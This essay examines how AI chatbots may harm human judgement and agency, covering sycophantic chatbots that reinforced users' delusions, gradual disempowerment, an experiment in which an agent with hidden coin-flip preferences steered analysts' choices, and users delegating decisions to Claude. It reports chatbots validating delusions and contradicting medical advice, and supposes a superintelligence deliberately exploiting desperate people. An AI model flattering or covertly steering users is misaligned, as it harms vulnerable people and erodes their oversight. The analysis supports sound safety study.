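Many people would become psychotic or suicidal even if chatbots did not exist. Suppose 0.15% of people plan suicide in a given week, they are as likely as anyone else to use ChatGPT, and those who use it tell it about their plans. OpenAI would find signs of suicidal planning in 0.15% of its users even if ChatGPT affected nobody. It would find the same share if ChatGPT had led 50,000 people to plan suicide and talked another 50,000 out of it.

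Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Someone with mania may sleep little and want to talk all night, when only a chatbot is available. Other causes are often present. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose mania was caused by a substance. The chatbot probably did not start his illness, but it appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, which could have made the illness worse. Soelberg had been through a divorce and had struggled with alcohol, according to the complaint on behalf of his own estate.

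*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is a fair assessment, but it does not mean chatbots are harmless. A chatbot could contribute to a death without being its only cause, as alcohol can contribute to a car crash on an icy road.

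Companies could test this better than outside researchers can. A company with a safer version of its chatbot could give that version to a random half of its users first, then compare how many people in each half later show signs of a crisis. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

So far, OpenAI has mainly published measures of how ChatGPT responds. It estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations. They agreed with each other in only 71% to 77% of cases, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Better replies probably make ChatGPT safer, but these figures do not measure how many users avoided harm.

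### Chatbots can also help

Some distressed people benefit from talking to a chatbot. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect than the case reports because participants were assigned at random. But it compared the chatbot only with a waiting list, and its results may not apply to general assistants.

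In a survey that the same researchers cite, 24% of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. Ending every conversation that mentions distress could therefore deprive many people of support, including some with nobody else to talk to. It might be better for the chatbot to continue the conversation without agreeing that the user is worthless or under attack. The conspiracy experiments showed that an AI can weaken a false belief by arguing against it, though delusions are by definition much harder to shift.

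### Vulnerable people and agreeable machines

The documented harm is severe but appears to affect a small share of users. Many of them were probably already vulnerable, though vulnerability can be hard to see. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say he had no history of mental health problems and had used ChatGPT only occasionally for almost three years, until he began asking it about philosophy that January (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). These are allegations, and parents can miss a teenager's distress. But Torres had no history of mental illness either, so people without a diagnosis may also be at risk.

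There is no evidence that any of these chatbots was trying to harm its user. The sycophantic chatbot in the simulation had no goal except to agree, and it could make the user just as sure of a true claim as of a false one. The state lawsuits accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy for commercial reasons, to increase engagement and build dependency.

A superintelligence that wanted to harm people could use the same loop deliberately. It could look for people who were already desperate, encourage their worst ideas and turn them against anyone who might help. Unlike Jones, it would not need guards or a remote settlement if people kept returning by choice. But these cases are weak evidence that it could do this to healthy people who had close friends and wanted to live.

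These cases are even weaker evidence that a superintelligence could make a large group destroy itself. A sycophantic chatbot tends to strengthen whatever each user already believes, so one person becomes convinced of a new theory of physics and another of a plot by his mother. Most of the Xhosa, by contrast, acted on the same prophecy. Chatbots may draw users towards some shared beliefs, since nine of the 19 logs included discussions of whether AI is conscious, and one user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide. An AI recruiting followers for a common cause might begin with people who believed they had to protect it.

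## Handing decisions to AI

The people whose chatbots reinforced their delusions were visibly harmed. It is harder to say what has gone wrong when someone follows good advice from an AI. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a short story about this, known to readers as "The Whispering Earring", in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012).

In the story, a magic earring whispers advice to whoever wears it. Its first advice is always "Better for you if you take me off", which it never repeats if the wearer ignores it. It then advises on major decisions, later on bedtimes and breakfasts, and finally on single muscle movements, in a language of clicks that the wearer learns to obey without thinking. The advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone, and it serves the wearer's own happiness. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following it, and most ended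 up rich and loved. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the thinking parts of their brains had wasted away.

Readers disagreed about whether the wearers had lost anything. One commenter asked why it mattered who was living such a successful life, as long as somebody was. Alexander asked in return whether the commenter would swallow a worm that ate their brain, took over their goals and then lived the same life better. A later essay, *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”*, defends the earring, arguing that anything able to reproduce a person's memories, goals and values must contain a model so accurate that it more or less is that person.

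Another commenter complained that the ruined brains made the earring too obviously evil, and so too easy to refuse. The commenter imagined glasses with a dial instead. At a low setting, junk food tastes slightly stale and swindlers look dishonest. Each turn of the dial makes good decisions easier, and the wearer chooses every turn. This is closer to how people use AI, because there is no clear moment at which they give up control.

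The earring in the story is never wrong, so its wearers never need the judgement they have lost. People who rely on real AI systems may one day need their own judgement to overrule them, because these systems make mistakes and their owners can change them.

### How a whole society could lose influence

Passivity is the least dramatic of the four routes to catastrophe described earlier. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest argument that it is a risk in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But in their view people also have influence because these systems depend on their work. A dictator needs soldiers who will obey, for example. If machines did the work,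 people would lose that influence, and their votes and strikes would count for less.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. Most of the economy is therefore people making things for other people, who can pay because they also work. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others, but AI might do the new tasks better too. Companies that insisted on human approval would be slower than their rivals. Employers and students would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make AI more necessary.

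People might get little warning, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while before they collapse. After the collapse, people could still be rich if they owned stock or received payments from the state, but they would make a shrinking proportion of the decisions. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

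The argument about culture assumes that beliefs and customs compete to spread. Harmful ones can spread widely, but a community that ruins itself stops passing them on. The Xhosa movement, for example, ended within about a year, when its followers were starving. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading however badly its human believers fared.

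Some evidence suggests that AI systems choose differently from people. Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and their colleagues had language models choose between product descriptions written by people and by GPT-4. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds*, the models picked GPT-4's version 89% of the time, while human raters picked it 36% of the time. The models are now old, and there were only 13 human raters. A preference for AI-written product descriptions is also weak evidence that models would prefer ideas that harm people.

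States need their citizens' taxes, labour and cooperation. Governments funded by oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes on AI companies to behave similarly. If it also had automated police, it would not have to worry about officers refusing orders. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so strong institutions can survive such income, but Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes.

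Changes in one area could make the others worse. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Remedies can also make things worse. If the state supported everyone who had lost their job, people would depend on a state that no longer relied on them.

### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may notice this happening and still fail to stop it, because any company or country that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. They suggest, as one modest step, measuring it, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes.

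Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only the feedback that makes things worse. Societies also resist, and he finds it implausible that people would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. People also react to what they expect to happen. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause upheaval before the AI exists. He also draws on the historian Alex Roland's point that technology makes new things possible but people decide whether to do them.

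Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but it gives no reason to expect resistance to succeed. Strikes work because employers need workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about labour, people who waited until AI could do most jobs would have lost one of their best ways to resist. The objection is therefore more reassuring about the early stages of the decline than the late ones.

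It is also uncertain who would end up with the power. If a few owners kept control of the AI systems, some humans would still hold power, though most people would have none. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control as well, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. This is the weakest part of their argument, since owners would have strong reasons to keep a way to stop their own machines.

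### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Supervision can also fail unnoticed, even when the supervisors are experts. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested this in an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to assess an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand it.

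Along the way, each analyst made four choices between two reasonable options, such as whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. A coin toss determined which option the AI agent would favour, and the researchers did not tell the analysts that it had a preference. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data and back down if the evidence went against it.

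Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports a range from 81% for the choice of which farms to include to 92% for the productivity measure. Analysts who ignored the agent would have matched its coin-flip choice about half the time. If the agent settled 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% independently, matching the agent by luck in half of those, the match rate would be 86%.

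Some analysts had already stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them and in only 6% when it agreed. Since the coin would put the agent on each side about equally often, these analysts ended up with its option roughly 77% of the time, the average of 60% and 94%. That is below the overall 86%, so forming an opinion first may give a little protection, but the analysts who had an opinion may also have known more.

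The agent seemed to have less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. By then, the analysts had results they could compare with the cooperative's threshold of a 3% to 4% rise in productivity. If there were about 25 analysts in each group, an 18-point gap would arise by chance about one time in five, so the agent's effect on the final recommendation is uncertain.

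However, the agent could still influence the results that the analysts compared with the threshold. Suppose a programme raises harvests by 5% per hectare, but farmers also spend more, so the harvest per unit of cost rises by only 2%. With a threshold of 3%, the analysts would expand the programme if they measured harvest per hectare, but not if they measured harvest per unit of cost. An analyst who let the agent choose the measure and then applied the threshold strictly would feel that the decision came from the data, even though it also depended on the agent's choice.

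When explaining their choices, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others.

They may have had good reason to go along with it, since both options were reasonable and the agent's arguments were supposed to be honest. Mediafax adds that these analysts took a median of 65 minutes and that three of the 50 made serious errors. Eleven others, who had chosen to work without AI, took 90 minutes, and six made serious errors. Those eleven were less experienced, so AI may explain only part of the difference. The experiment covered a single task, and the researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences, so its influence in everyday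 work is probably smaller.

The danger is greater when many people use the same agent. If ten research teams all accept the same arbitrary preference, they will tend to reach similar conclusions and appear to confirm one another. The researchers warn, in a passage quoted in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, that AI preferences that nobody chose could affect important policies. Such preferences may also arise without random assignment. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that some agents analysed identical numbers differently depending on what the numbers were said to represent.

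### What people hand over in private

To see how ordinary users rely on AI, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used software that rates conversations without showing them to the researchers, and looked for three risks:

- **Distorted beliefs.** The conversation could leave the user believing something false, for example because Claude confirmed that people were persecuting them.
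- **Distorted value judgements.** The user lets Claude decide what is right or what matters, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Distorted actions.** The user lets Claude make or carry out a personal decision that ought to reflect their own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Even low rates affect many people when millions use a chatbot.

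Some users asked Claude to write every message they sent to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude told them exactly what to say, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. As with sycophancy, companies that train chatbots on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. The ratings could also mean that many people want someone else to decide, but a rating given during a conversation can't show whether the user regretted it later.

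Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different kinds of people may have started rating conversations.

The study measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone believed or did afterwards. Its two lead authors also worked for Claude's maker, Anthropic, when the study came out. Its definition of disempowerment matters even more for the question of passivity, because it covers only people whose beliefs are false or whose judgements or actions don't fit their values. By this definition, a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered, which seems right. But neither is a town council that approves good budgets unread, as long as the budgets match what the councillors want.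 The low rates are therefore only weak evidence that passivity is rare.

### Losing the ability to notice

People may not notice that an AI is serving them badly if they have nothing to compare it with. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that each employee had a budget of $100 and that the agents haggled without checking with the employees. Those with a stronger model got better deals, and those with a weaker one did not notice their disadvantage. This was a small pilot with volunteers from an AI company, but most people would struggle to spot a slightly bad deal without seeing anyone else's.

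Knowing the subject seems to help people resist persuasion by an AI. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people received investment advice from an AI. The more experienced investors followed the advice less than the less experienced ones did, even though they rated the AI as more morally trustworthy. This suggests that knowledge protects people better than distrust does, but the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

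People also need to see an adviser's reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose among several AI advisers. When they could read the advice, they preferred advisers that shared their values but reached a different decision over advisers that reached their preferred decision for other reasons, by about 10 percentage points. That gap almost disappeared when they had to pick advisers for new tasks without seeing how each would handle them. People who can't see the reasoning may choose an adviser because it has agreed with them before, which would favour sycophantic ones.

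It is less clear how much skill people lose by relying on AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on AI. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, about a fifth of those people said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Roughly a quarter of all respondents said they would struggle. People who worry about dependence may take care to avoid it, or people who depend on AI may have stopped worrying. Respondents did not take a skills test, and people may not notice they have lost a skill until they need it.

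A profession could also lose a skill without any of its members getting worse. Paralegals and junior analysts become experts partly by doing routine work, and one of Anthropic's open research questions is how people will become experts if AI does that work. Today's senior lawyers could still check an AI's contracts well until they retired, but there might be nobody to replace them.

### Telling delegation from passivity

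The amount of work people hand over is a poor measure of passivity. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) says that three quarters of companies working with Claude gave it whole tasks. But Anthropic analysed about 400,000 programming sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Patients let surgeons operate on them without becoming passive, because they can ask for a second opinion or say no.

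A better test is whether people can still notice errors, reject the AI's proposals and take the decision back. The table applies this test to the experiment and some invented cases.

| Situation | Can they notice errors? | Can they refuse? | Can they take the decision back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver uses satellite navigation in her home town | Yes, she knows the roads | Yes | Yes, at once |
| A council's finance staff check the AI's budget and draft part of it themselves | Usually | Yes | Yes, with some delay |
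| A council approves the AI's budget unread, after its finance staff have left | Rarely | Only on paper | Only after hiring and training new staff |
| The 50 analysts | Often, but few acknowledged the agent's influence | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who has worn the earring for years | No | No | No |

People can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. Hospital staff might know that their scheduling system makes mistakes but no longer be able to draw up a rota by hand. Refusing can also be harder than it looks, as it was for Milgram's volunteers, even though they were free to walk out. A councillor who rejects an AI's proposed budget has to justify the decision to colleagues who want to finish the meeting, and may have no alternative to offer.

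Some safeguards take little effort. The researchers who ran the analyst experiment suggest that agents should present the case for both options and ask for the expert's opinion before giving their own. They also want organisations to decide in advance which decisions people must make themselves. A council could go further and plant a false figure in one draft budget a year. If nobody caught it, the councillors would have evidence that their vote no longer protected against errors in the budget.

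One of the earring story's first readers proposed a similar rule. The reader would wear the earring for a day or two each week, and take it off for a month if it ever gave advice with no plausible reason behind it. The wearer would keep using their own judgement, but a rival who wore the earring every day would make better decisions on the other days. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to make such rules hard to keep.
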